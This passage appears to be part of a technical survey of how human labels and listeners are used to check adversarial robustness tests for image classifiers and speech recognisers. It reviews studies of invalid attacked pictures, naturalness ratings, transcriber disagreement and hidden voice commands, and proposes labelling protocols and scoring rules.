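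By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer matched their labels. For about 284 (39%) of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the people gave the same answer, which differed from the label. These pictures clearly showed another category, such as a cat that now looked like a bird. The researchers describe the other invalid pictures as ambiguous, with no clearly recognisable object. Under the oracle definition, the model is right to label the altered cat a bird, and it cannot be wrong about an ambiguous picture, because such a picture has no correct label.

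The researchers then recalculated the model's score without the invalid pictures and estimated how well people would do on the same test:

| | All 10,000 pictures | The 9,273 left after removing 727 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers by the model | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| Model's score | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| The model's failures that an average viewer got right | About 1,675 of 2,629 | About 1,574 of 1,902 |
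| Estimated human score | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimates of human accuracy are based on the assumption that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the model got right. Adding the 1,675 others that an average viewer labelled correctly gives 9,046 out of 10,000. For the valid pictures, the estimate is (7,371 + 1,574) / 9,273, or 96.46%. GPT-4 correctly labelled only 1,160 of the 2,629 pictures that the model got wrong, which would give it 85.31% on all pictures by the same method.

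Removing the invalid pictures raises both the model's score and people's score by about six points, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures can explain why even a careful person would fall short of 100% on this test, but they explain almost none of that gap.

The viewers would have made some of their mistakes even without an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that the three viewers scored 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. The average viewer labeled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, so if the 25% means percentage points, the score on the originals was about 89%. That viewer would then have gotten about 300 of these pictures wrong before any attack and about 650 more because of it, so nearly a third of the errors would come from pictures that were already hard or had doubtful labels.

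### A second route to 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues had already arrived at a limit near 90% by extrapolating from models. They trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of artificial training pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. For artificial pictures as good as real ones, it is:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

L is the loss, which combines error on clean and attacked pictures, N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of training pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but the 0.48 remains. The researchers fitted a straight line to their networks to convert loss into accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of 89.8%, close to the human estimate of 90.46%.

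The researchers take the match as a sign that invalid pictures cause the plateau. The explanation is plausible, since a model that classified pictures exactly as people do would still lose a point whenever an attack changed the picture's label. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a limit anywhere in the high eighties would fit their data about as well. A second formula, which fits the lowest-quality training data better, leaves a loss of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 86.8%. Both fits rely on an attack that gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack does. Their best network scored 74%, so the plateau lies about 16 points beyond anything they observed.

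The two limits also describe different things, because each network in the extrapolation faces an attack designed to fool it, while the people saw pictures designed to fool one particular network. Bartoldson and colleagues say their figures don't show how people would do if the attack were designed to fool them. Experiments that tried to mislead people suggest they would do worse.

### How far to trust the count

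The three viewers worked on the study and knew that every picture came from a successful attack. The web page they used was headed "Guess the perturbed image!" and showed a running score, including how often they had agreed with the network. Someone who sees a faint dog and knows that the network was wrong can reason that the answer is probably not "dog". This would help viewers recover original labels that an ordinary viewer would miss, so the true number of invalid pictures may be higher than 727.

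The rule for validity is also lenient. Suppose an attacked picture looks equally like a cat and a dog, and all four raters guess between the two with low confidence. At least two will choose the original label 69% of the time, and the picture will count as valid. A picture also counts as valid if one rater is confident of the original label and the other three confidently disagree. A 70% agreement threshold, which Tramèr and colleagues used for handwritten digits, would require three of the four raters to choose the original label.

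The clean comparison is also flawed, because the page showed each original straight after its attacked version. A viewer's guess about the attacked image could influence their answer for the original, which might raise or lower the clean score.

Nobody tested the assumption that people are right wherever the model is. If they were wrong on 1% of the 7,371 pictures, the human estimate would fall from 90.46% to 89.7%, and at 5% it would fall to 86.8%. Robust models and people do disagree on some images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested 17 models from RobustBench on pictures chosen to make other models disagree. The models matched a participant's answer 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. Choosing pictures this way exaggerates the difference, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people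 and the model would agree on all 7,371 attacked pictures. Checking only the model's failures also misses invariance examples.

The most serious difficulty is that Bartoldson and colleagues propose to remove the 727 pictures from the benchmark. These pictures became invalid in an attack on one network, and that network failed on all of them. Suppose a second model also scores 7,371 out of 10,000 but withstands the attack on 300 of the 727. After the removal, the first model scores 7,371 / 9,273, or 79.49%, and the second scores 7,071 / 9,273, or 76.25%. Two equally good models now appear three points apart, only because the tester chose which pictures to remove from the first model's failures.

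Checking each model's own failures would avoid this bias, though the models would then have different test sets. Researchers would also need to repeat the check as models improve, because attacks on better models seem to produce more invalid pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, in which people were easier to fool with pictures made by attacking robust networks. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes an earlier study by Riccio and Tonella, which similarly found that artificial inputs that made a system fail were more likely to be invalid if the system was good. A better model makes fewer mistakes on recognisable pictures, so unrecognisable ones make up a larger share of its mistakes.

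The 2023 image-generation study gives another example of this selection. Its 60 viewers also labelled pictures that the generator had made from scratch. The majority label was correct for 94% of the ordinary pictures. This fell to 70% when the researchers steered the generator towards fooling the classifier and kept only the pictures that did.

There is little later support for the count of 727. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience in Lausanne saw two attacked pictures, both within 8/255, and chose the same wrong labels as the model. In one, the attack had turned a house into a road. This confirms that such pictures exist but can't show how common they are, because the audience saw only two and chose from a short list of categories. Bartoldson and colleagues published some of their pictures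 as an online quiz so that others could check the labels.

### Measuring whether people notice

The best-designed study of stealth so far is *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025). It covers attacks with no set limit on how much they change the pixels, such as recolouring part of a photograph or redrawing it with an image generator. *SCOOTER* counts an attack as successful only if the most popular human label stays the same, the model gives a different label, and people find the picture about as natural as a real photograph. Its experiments measure the third condition, how natural the pictures look.

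They began with 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each have only one object in the revised labels by Beyer and colleagues. This excludes pictures in which an attacker could "fool" the model into naming a second object that is really there. They ran six attacks on an adversarially trained network. Between 50 and 74 people completed the study for each attack, 346 in total.

Participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. In the main part, each person rated 50 real and 50 attacked pictures on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further pictures served as attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more. They did not deliberately show anyone a picture next to its original.

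An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that two sets of ratings have the same average. If it finds no difference, the attack may be invisible, or the study may be too small. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the average ratings for real and attacked pictures differ by more than 0.2 points. The attack passes only if the data rule this out. They chose 0.2 because the average rating of real pictures varied by about that much between random groups of 50 participants.

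| Attack | Pictures that fooled the network | Average rating, real | Average rating, attacked | Attacked pictures that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 89% |
| cAdv (colour) | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 95% |
| DiffAttack (image generator) | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP (image generator) | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 29% |
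| ACA (image generator) | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 61% |

All six attacks failed. Even for AdvPP, the gap between real and attacked pictures was 1.11 points, more than five times the limit. AdvPP also made people doubt the real photographs, which got their lowest average rating of the six main experiments, and participants took longer to finish. A seventh attack, tested later with another 50 people, had a gap of 1.01 points and fooled the network on only 4% of pictures.

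These results don't show whether the pictures kept their labels. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's output as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. Some of ACA's successes may therefore be pictures that people would label differently. A better attack of this kind could produce realistic photographs that pass the noticing test but show the wrong object.

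### Using models as substitute raters

Fazlija and colleagues paid about £215 ($293) for a human study of one attack. Having GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rate up to 2,966 attacked pictures cost less than $5. GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs positively and, for four attacks, about nine in ten of the attacked pictures negatively. But it caught only 29% of the AdvPP pictures. Its average rating for them was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's was −0.52. GPT-4o can therefore reject crude attacks cheaply, but it failed on the attack that people also found hardest to spot, where a tester most needs a reliable answer.

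Standard measures of image quality did worse. A combined score from eight of them ranked Natural Color Fool best of the six attacks, although people found it the most obvious. TOPIQ, which compares each attacked picture with its original, came closest to people's ratings, but its correlation with them rarely exceeded 0.3.

Some automatic checks measure only whether an input resembles the training data, so an ordinary picture of a dog passes even if its label is "horse". *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) rejects these checks for that reason. The study instead used 364 people, two for each picture, who could choose a category or mark the picture as invalid.

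A model that names the object is closer to what a tester needs, but an attack can mislead it too. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 44% of Bartoldson and colleagues' attacked pictures, compared with 64% for the average person. A tester who relied on GPT-4 alone would have called 1,469 pictures invalid, twice as many as the panel did.

*VLTest* (2026) searches for errors in models that answer questions about images, and uses an automatic check to discard altered images whose correct answer may have changed. The check agreed with human annotators in 95.6% of cases, but a check that approved every image would have agreed in about 86.5%, because that share of the altered images kept their expected answer. A tester needs to know how many of the invalid images the check catches.

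A model's answers can also be unstable even when its overall agreement with people doesn't change. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had 13 models decide whether phrases in 200 sentences were literal or figurative. Although the models were told to judge the sentence alone, adding a picture changed about 20% of their labels, whether it showed the right meaning or the wrong one. Their overall agreement with human annotators stayed the same. The effect also appeared in the seven models that had passed a statistical test for replacing human annotators. Naming objects in attacked photographs is a very different task, but there too, a model that passes such a test with one prompt and layout has to pass it again when either changes.

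For now, a model is most useful for picking out the images most likely to be invalid, so that people can check those first. The tester also needs people to label a random sample of the images the model approved, because otherwise nobody would find the invalid ones it missed.

### A protocol for checking labels

A tester could label a random sample of 300 of the WideResNet's 2,629 failures, instead of all 10,000 pictures, and still get a useful estimate of how many failures are invalid. If 28% of the sample were invalid, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, which corresponds to 1.3 points of robust accuracy. The tester should separate pictures that the model mislabelled before the attack from those it mislabelled only afterwards.

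The tester should also sample 300 of the 7,371 pictures on which the attack failed and, for each one, show people the altered version that came closest to changing the model's answer. If people kept the original label on all 300, they would probably change it on fewer than 1% of such versions across all 7,371 pictures. This check replaces the assumption that people keep the original label whenever the model does.

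The viewers should come from outside the research team and shouldn't know which pictures an attack has changed or what the model answered. As a control, the tester should show the unaltered version of each sampled picture to different people, so that nobody can compare the two. The tester mixes attacked and clean pictures at random and gives no feedback on individual answers. Including a few unmistakable pictures lets the tester identify people who aren't paying attention. More elaborate screening may not be worth the trouble. When Fazlija and colleagues tried stricter filters, average ratings changed by at most about 0.04 points.

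For a dataset with ten categories, testers should ask viewers "What does this picture show?" and offer all ten as answers, along with "something else" and "can't tell". Testers who also want to know whether people notice the attack should ask that in a separate study, because the question would make viewers suspicious of what they see. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so viewers need a shortlist that includes the original label, the model's answer and several similar categories. A list of only two or three could push viewers towards the attacker's choice.

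Before collecting any answers, the tester should set the share of viewers who must agree on a label. With 20 viewers and a 70% threshold, a label needs 14 votes. If 85% of all viewers would choose the original label, it will reach 14 votes about 98% of the time. With only five viewers, it needs four votes and will fall short about one time in six, so a tester using small panels would discard many good pictures. Each attacked picture then keeps its label, gains a new one or has no agreed label. If the clean version has no agreed label either, the attack didn't cause the disagreement.

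The two samples and their controls come to 1,200 pictures, or 24,000 answers at 20 per picture. If each person judges 100 pictures, that takes 240 people. Fazlija and colleagues paid £2.70 for a session of about that length, so the whole check would cost around £650, plus fees and payments to people who fail the screening.

The report should give the ordinary robust accuracy first, because it is the only score that uses the same pictures and labels for every model. The corrected score should appear next to it, with the number of invalid pictures, the agreement rule and the model that the attack targeted. For the WideResNet, the two scores would be 73.71% on all pictures and 79.49% without the 727 that the attack on it made invalid. Publishing the attacked pictures and the individual votes lets other testers apply a stricter or looser rule to the same votes.

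## Recordings: what listeners hear and how attacked audio is checked

A speech-recognition test uses a transcript as its ground truth. Someone listened to the recording and typed what they heard, so the transcript depends on their hearing, their spelling rules and how long they spent on it. These factors affect a model's score even if nobody attacks the recording.

### How word error rate counts differences

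Testers line up the model's transcript with the reference transcript and count the substituted words (S), the missing words, or deletions (D), and the extra words, or insertions (I). If the reference has N words:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference is "i'm gonna go" and the model writes "i am going to go". Turning "i'm gonna" into "i am going to" takes two substitutions and two insertions, so the word error rate is 4/3, or 133%, although the model recognized every word correctly. If the two transcripts swapped roles, there would still be four edits, but the reference would have five words, so the rate would be 80%.

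*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) points out that a word-by-word comparison treats the difference between "gonna" and "going to" like any other. It gives "I had a bit of Giza" for "I had a bit of dessert" as an example of a real mistake. That mistake counts as one substitution, while writing "going to" for "gonna" counts as two edits, even though it is harmless.

Very short recordings exaggerate the problem. Testers can reduce it by dividing the total edits by the total reference words across a whole test, but the spelling differences still count as errors.

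### How far professional transcribers disagree

The best-known measurements come from Switchboard and CallHome, two sets of recorded telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, while the callers in CallHome are friends and relatives who talk about whatever they like. The standard test from 2000 contains about 21,000 words from each set.

For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues added these calls to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription company without telling the transcribers that the calls were special. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. Microsoft's speech recogniser made slightly fewer errors than the professionals, and the researchers announced that it had reached human parity.

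Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, doubted the human figures and commissioned their own. Three transcribers worked independently, and a fourth checked their work. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of audio.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribers hired by Xiong and colleagues | 5.9% | 11.3% |
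| Microsoft's recogniser, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Three transcribers hired by Saon and colleagues, before checking | 5.3% to 6.1% | 6.9% to 8.7% |
| The same three, after checking | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| IBM's recogniser, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard, Microsoft's lead over the professionals was 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 words. On CallHome, its recogniser narrowly beat one group of professionals and was about four points behind the best transcriber in the other. Saon and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the human scores on CallHome to words the earlier transcribers left out. The claim of parity therefore depended heavily on how thoroughly the human transcribers worked.

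Each of these rates also measures the distance from a single reference transcript made by other people. The best transcriber's most common differences from the CallHome reference included a hesitation sound versus "oh" (28 times), "was" versus "is" (22 times) and "yeah" versus "yep" (10 times). Another ten came from a name written "Bentsy" in one transcript and "Benji" in the other, and someone who doesn't know the family can't easily tell which is right.

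Formatting rules also affect measured error rates. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) reports the transcribers' error rates of 5.9% and 11.3% after the researchers adjusted these rules by trial and error to favour the transcribers, which they called "cheating". They also stressed that conversational speech is inherently ambiguous.

Transcribing more carefully reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. Xiong and colleagues cite a study of other telephone calls in which transcribers differed by 9.6% when they worked quickly and by 4.1% to 4.5% when they worked very carefully. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) reports that 95% of the differences between the careful transcripts were judgement calls caused by contractions, hesitations, and fast or difficult speech, so further checking would not settle most of them.

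Transcribers who follow different conventions can differ even more. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compared four human transcripts of the same African American English speech and found word error rates of 10% to 20% between pairs. Some transcribers write down every "um" and repeated word, while others tidy up the speech. In *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022), three transcribers differed by 7.8% to 9.5%. Ignoring capital letters, which are inaudible, reduced these differences by between half a point and one point. A model with a 10% word error rate against one transcript may therefore be as good as a second professional.

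Listeners can also disagree about a single clear word. In 2018 a short recording spread online in which some people heard "Laurel" and others "Yanny". The speaker had read "laurel" for an online dictionary, so that is the label for what was said, but there is no agreed label for what people hear. Boosting the high frequencies makes more people hear "Yanny", so what a person hears can also depend on the loudspeaker.

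### Why attacks on sound need different tests

Some attackers add quiet noise to speech or music so that a speech recogniser transcribes a sentence of their choice. Others alter speech so that the recogniser gets the words wrong but people can still understand them. Still others produce hidden voice commands, which sound like noise to people but which a recogniser transcribes as commands.

**Masking.** A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression relies on this effect to discard parts of a recording that people wouldn't hear. Researchers use the same models of hearing to calculate a masking threshold, which is the level below which an added sound should be inaudible at a given moment and frequency. They can then measure a perturbation by how far it rises above the threshold:

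audible excess = the average, over all frequencies, of max(0, level of the added sound − masking threshold)

An added sound of 40 decibels contributes nothing where the threshold is 45 decibels, but 10 where the threshold is 30. The permitted change therefore varies with the recording and can be large during a loud vowel and tiny during a pause.

A perturbation can be stronger by this measure but harder to hear. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared an attack that used masking with one that limited only the overall size of the change. The masked perturbations had about 37 times as much energy relative to the speech, but listeners judged 36% of those recordings clean, compared with 14% for the other attack.

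The thresholds only estimate what people hear. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) lowered its thresholds by 12 decibels because listeners in earlier studies had detected changes that should have been inaudible.

**Replay.** If an attacker plays the sound through a loudspeaker, the room adds echoes, and the loudspeaker and microphone change the sound further. To work despite these changes, an attack usually needs louder perturbations, which are easier to notice, and many attacks still fail. Ettenhofer and colleagues played theirs in a small office with the microphone 50 centimetres away, and in the main test no recording produced the attacker's exact sentence. When a test concerns a device in a room, the listeners should hear the sound there, or at least a recording made at the device's position, because the model no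 longer receives the original file.

**Word sequences.** A transcript can be partly right, so the usual pass-or-fail rule fits poorly. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked a recogniser that had a word error rate of only 4.47% on 1,000 clean sentences but transcribed just 58.6% of them perfectly. If robust accuracy required a perfect transcript, the recogniser would fail on 41.4% of the sentences before any attack.

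Readers also have to check which reference a study used to calculate word error rate. Qin and colleagues compare the model's output with the attacker's sentence, so their word error rate of 0% for attacked recordings means that the attack always succeeded.

### What listeners noticed and what they understood

As with pictures, people may notice that something is wrong with a recording and still understand every word. The main studies asked about different things, so their results don't all measure the same kind of "imperceptibility".

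| Study | Listeners | Task | Unaltered recordings | Attacked recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schönherr and colleagues, 2018 | 22 non-native English speakers | Type the words | 12.59% word error rate | 12.61% word error rate |
| Qin and colleagues, masked attack | Crowd workers | Say whether there is background noise | 19% heard noise | 23% heard noise |
| Qin and colleagues, masked attack built for replay | Crowd workers | Say whether there is background noise | 6% heard noise | 83% heard noise |
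| Abdullah and colleagues, 2019 | 61 crowd workers, by telephone | Type the words | 98% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues | 25 colleagues and friends | Say whether the recording is clean | 82% judged clean | 36% judged clean with masking, 6% with masking and replay |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | 15 audio researchers | Tell original from attacked | 50% expected by chance | 59% correct |
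| Tay and colleagues, 2021 | 7 native-level English speakers | Type the words | 7% word error rate | 8% to 77% word error rate |

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, ran the most direct check of whether an attack changed the words listeners heard. Their listeners sat in a soundproof room with headphones and could replay each clip as often as they liked. Each person transcribed nine original and nine attacked sentences from newspaper text, and the researchers corrected typing mistakes and misspelt names before scoring. The error rates for original and attacked sentences were almost identical, at more than 12%. Without the original sentences for comparison, a tester might have blamed the attack for those errors.

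In a separate test, 27 listeners compared versions of the same recording and usually rated the original higher. So the attack was often audible in a direct comparison, but it didn't make the sentences harder to transcribe.

Qin and colleagues tested only whether people notice an attack. Each of their 80 participants answered one of three questions about 20 sets of clips. For the attack not built for replay, participants were barely more likely to hear noise in an attacked clip than in a clean one. When they heard both versions, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They called an attacked clip identical to its original 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same file. These results support the claim that the attack is hard to notice, especially without the original, but they don't directly show which words people heard.

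The version built for replay was far more obvious. Its result also shows that the other clips in a study affect people's answers. Listeners heard noise in 19% of clean clips in one study, but in only 6% in another that included very noisy clips. Qin and colleagues think the noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognise as clean. Testers who compare attacks across studies therefore need to compare the clean controls too.

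Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, telephoned listeners and played them a conversation of about a minute with some parts altered. The researchers wanted to protect callers from automated surveillance, so people had to be able to understand the altered words. Listeners' accuracy fell from 98% to 90%, with a p-value of 0.024. The researchers had set their significance threshold at 0.01, so they concluded that the alterations created "no obstacle for human comprehension".

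The study was too small to support that conclusion. The published averages and test statistic fit a result in which 60 of the 61 people got the unaltered part right and 55 got the altered part right, with five people failing only on the altered part. By the kind of test the researchers used, the true drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 percentage points. But five people are little evidence of harm, and the researchers report that the wrong transcripts mostly lacked sentences from the start of the call and contained no misheard words.

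Ettenhofer and colleagues found that most listeners noticed the attacks, but everyone who transcribed a recording got the words right. Each person transcribed only one of five versions, so there were about five transcripts per version. Five correct transcripts out of five are compatible with as many as 45% of all listeners making a mistake. Combining the four attacked versions still leaves that figure at about 14%.

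Schwarzer and colleagues attack a model that removes background noise from speech. Its correct output is a clean recording, so people have to judge the output as well as the input. The 15 researchers who transcribed the audio understood almost nothing of the output after an attack. They understood the attacked input reasonably well, but the transcription task didn't include the unattacked input, so we can't tell from it whether the perturbation made the speech slightly harder to follow.

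The same people could tell original from attacked clips 59% of the time. That would be clearly better than guessing if the 180 answers were independent, but every listener heard the same 12 pairs, some pairs were much easier to tell apart than others, and some listeners were much more accurate. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling both listeners and clips, and got a lower limit of 47.8%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. They describe the result as preliminary support for imperceptibility and acknowledge that a less conservative test might find a difference.

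Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, laid a competing sound over speech at five levels. When the added sound was 15 decibels quieter than the speech, the human word error rate was 10%, compared with 7% for clean speech, while that of the recogniser DeepSpeech rose from 13% to 35%. When the two sounds were equally loud, the human rate reached 77% and DeepSpeech's 103%. At that level the reference transcript no longer describes what people hear, so the model's failure isn't evidence of a weakness specific to the model. The exact human figures are uncertain because each of the seven people transcribed only one of the seven kinds of recording, so a difference between two kinds could be a difference between two people.

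### "Meaningless" commands that people partly understand

A transcription test can also underestimate what people hear. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and others reported that nobody could transcribe their most heavily distorted voice commands, and that listeners didn't believe the commands were speech. On that evidence, a panel used as a labelling oracle would label the recordings as wordless, and a recogniser that found a command in them would count as wrong.

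In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) distorted familiar phrases with the same method and gave people easier tasks. They recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk for each of five experiments and kept an average of 77% after checks on attention and sound quality. They fixed their hypotheses, sample sizes and exclusion rules in advance.

In the first experiment, people heard a distorted phrase played forwards and backwards, and had to choose the version with English speech in it. The two versions matched in length, loudness and average pitch, so people couldn't use those to choose. In the second experiment, they heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was speech.

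The next two experiments tested whether people understood any of the words. The researchers cut the last word from phrases such as "it is no use crying over spilled milk" and asked people to choose between the right ending and the ending of another phrase. The options might have helped people work out what they had heard, so in the fourth experiment the researchers hid them until the clip had finished. People who answered without replaying the clip were right 69.8% of the time.

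The fifth experiment used sums such as "six minus two", and people chose between two answers. Someone who heard only "minus" could improve their chances by choosing the smaller number. Lepori and Firestone therefore looked separately at the sums where this strategy gives the wrong answer, and people still got 67.8% of them right.

| Task | Correct answers | Share known if people guessed the rest |
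|---|---|---|
| Choose the clip that contains speech | 70.6% | 41% |
| Decide whether one clip is speech | 62.2% | 24% |
| Choose the missing last word | 67.6% | 35% |
| Choose the last word, with options shown afterwards | 67.8% | 36% |
| Choose the answer to a sum | 64.6% | 29% |

The last column corrects for lucky guesses. If someone knows the answer on 35% of trials and guesses on the other 65%, they will be right on 35% + 32.5% = 67.5% of trials. The model is simplified, since people can also have a vague impression that is better than a guess, but it helps to interpret the scores. People clearly understood some of the clips, but not most of them.

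Conditions in the experiments were more favourable to listeners than in ordinary life. Listeners knew that the recordings might contain English messages, whereas someone whose phone suddenly receives a burst of noise has no such warning. The third and fourth experiments also used the 20 phrases that listeners had most easily recognised as speech. In the second experiment, people mistook 38.5% of the backwards clips for speech, so a suspicious phone owner would raise many false alarms.

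The right task depends on the purpose of the test. Lepori and Firestone argue that even partial understanding matters for security, because a person who catches only "9-1-1" may realise what the phone is about to do. To find out how often that happens, a tester should play the command to people who are busy with something else and see whether they react. To compare human and machine hearing, the tester should give both the same task, because a person choosing between "milk" and "medicine" has an easier job than a recogniser transcribing a whole sentence.

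The agreement threshold has to fit the task as well. Seventy per cent agreement is strong evidence when people choose among ten digits, but weaker evidence when they choose between two options, because people who understood nothing would still be right half the time.

These results also limit what we can conclude from the other studies of sentences hidden under speech or music. Schönherr and colleagues concluded that nobody could understand the hidden text, because their listeners typed none of it except common short words such as "is" and "the". But they had asked listeners to type whatever they understood, and that kind of task had missed partial understanding of hidden commands. Ettenhofer and colleagues told their listeners to note any words in the background, and one person correctly heard "please" from the attacker's "Please open the door" in the attack that didn't use masking. A stricter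 test would be to give listeners the hidden sentence and a similar one, and ask which they had heard.

### Tests of audio language models

Newer models can answer questions about recordings as well as transcribe them. In *AudioTrust*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 of these audio language models on more than 4,420 recordings. Their robustness tests included background noise, overlapping speakers and distorted sound. Most commercial models did better on these tests than most open ones.

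Human experts agreed with more than 97% of the benchmark's automated measurements and results. This agreement is useful evidence about the grading, but it doesn't show what listeners can hear. Suppose traffic noise covers the word "not" in a recording, and a model leaves the word out of its transcript. An automated grader and an expert who both read the intended transcript will agree that the model got the sentence wrong, even if no listener could have heard the word.

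Other items depend on how people interpret a sound. One task pairs fast footsteps with a description of peaceful rain and tests whether the model detects the contradiction. Another adds a cathedral echo to casual conversation. Before counting a model's answer as an error, a tester should find out whether people recognise the footsteps and notice the echo without being told. The benchmark also uses synthetic voices to represent attributes such as age, accent and personality. Only listeners can confirm that a voice sounds old or calm, because the instructions given to the voice generator show only what the designers wanted.

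### A listening protocol

A tester could adapt the protocol for attacked images to sound. The tester would again mix clean and attacked recordings at random and ask separate participants whether they notice the attack. The following version checks 300 recordings of about ten seconds each.

The tester first writes down how to spell contractions, numbers and names, and whether to include "um", repeated words and half-finished words. Transcribers need a way to mark a passage as unclear, so they don't have to guess. They should speak the language and dialect of the recordings well. The tester should report whether the transcribers used headphones.

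Five people transcribe each original recording, and five others transcribe its attacked version. Nobody transcribes the same sentence twice or sees the reference transcript or the model's output, because knowing the words makes them much easier to hear in a distorted recording. People can replay each clip. The work would take about 108 hours at 13 hours per hour of audio, the rate in the careful transcription project by Saon and colleagues.

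For commands that are supposed to be unintelligible, another group of listeners should decide whether each clip contains speech, then choose between possible messages that they see only after the clip ends. The same clips played backwards can serve as controls.

The tester should also decide in advance how large a loss of understanding would matter, for example a rise of two percentage points in word error, and use an equivalence test to rule out a larger loss. Fazlija and colleagues did this with ratings of altered photographs.

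### A score that allows for disagreement

Before comparing transcripts, the tester converts accepted variants to one form, so that "i'm gonna go" and "i am going to go" count as the same. The same rules must apply to transcripts from people and models, and the tester should set them before seeing the results.

The remaining differences include real uncertainty about the words. Instead of choosing one transcript as the truth, the tester can keep all five and calculate two averages for each attacked recording:

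model error = the average word error rate between the model's transcript and each person's

human error = the average word error rate between one person's transcript and another's

The model's excess error is the first average minus the second. An excess of zero means the model differs from the listeners about as much as they differ from each other.

Suppose three listeners write "she was at the lake" and two write "she is at the lake". The versions differ in one of five words, or 20%. Six of the ten pairs of listeners differ, so the human error is 12%. The table compares the new score with ordinary scoring, which uses the majority's sentence as the only reference.

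| Model's transcript | Error against one reference | Average error against five listeners | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she was at the lake" | 0% | 8% | −4 points |
| "she is at the lake" | 20% | 12% | 0 points |
| "she was at the bank" | 20% | 28% | +16 points |

Ordinary scoring treats "is" and "bank" as equally bad, but the excess error distinguishes "is", which two of the five listeners heard, from "bank", which nobody heard.

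Some testers may prefer to compare the model with the closest human transcript. That is also reasonable, but having more references makes a close match more likely. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to compare each listener with the other four, and the model with four listeners at a time.

For a pass-or-fail score, the tester can set a limit on the excess error and count a recording as robust if the model stays within that limit under the strongest attack. But some words matter more than others. A voice assistant that transcribes "don't call" as "call" makes one or two word errors and does the opposite of what its owner wanted. For such systems, the tester should also record whether the model would have taken the right action.

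If the five transcripts of an attacked recording have little in common, the human error is high and almost any output will look acceptable. The tester should therefore set a maximum human error in advance and report recordings above it separately, as having no agreed transcript. If the transcripts agree with each other but differ from those of the original recording, the attack has changed what people hear, so the original words are no longer a fair reference.

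## Building tests from items whose answer is not in doubt

A tester can try to keep disagreement about the right answer out of the test instead of measuring it. One way is to use only items on which people agree. The other is to replace perceptual tasks with ones whose answers can be computed or proved.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no perturbation budget. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers receive the model and its code and may submit any image, including an ordinary photograph that fools it. A single image breaks the defence if the human judges unanimously see one of the two objects and the model confidently labels it as the other. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

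If attacks aren't confined to a norm ball, an attacked image may have no original whose label the tester can reuse, so people have to label every submission. If the judges don't all agree on a label, the image doesn't count, whatever the model answers. In effect, this is the oracle definition with an agreement threshold of 100%.

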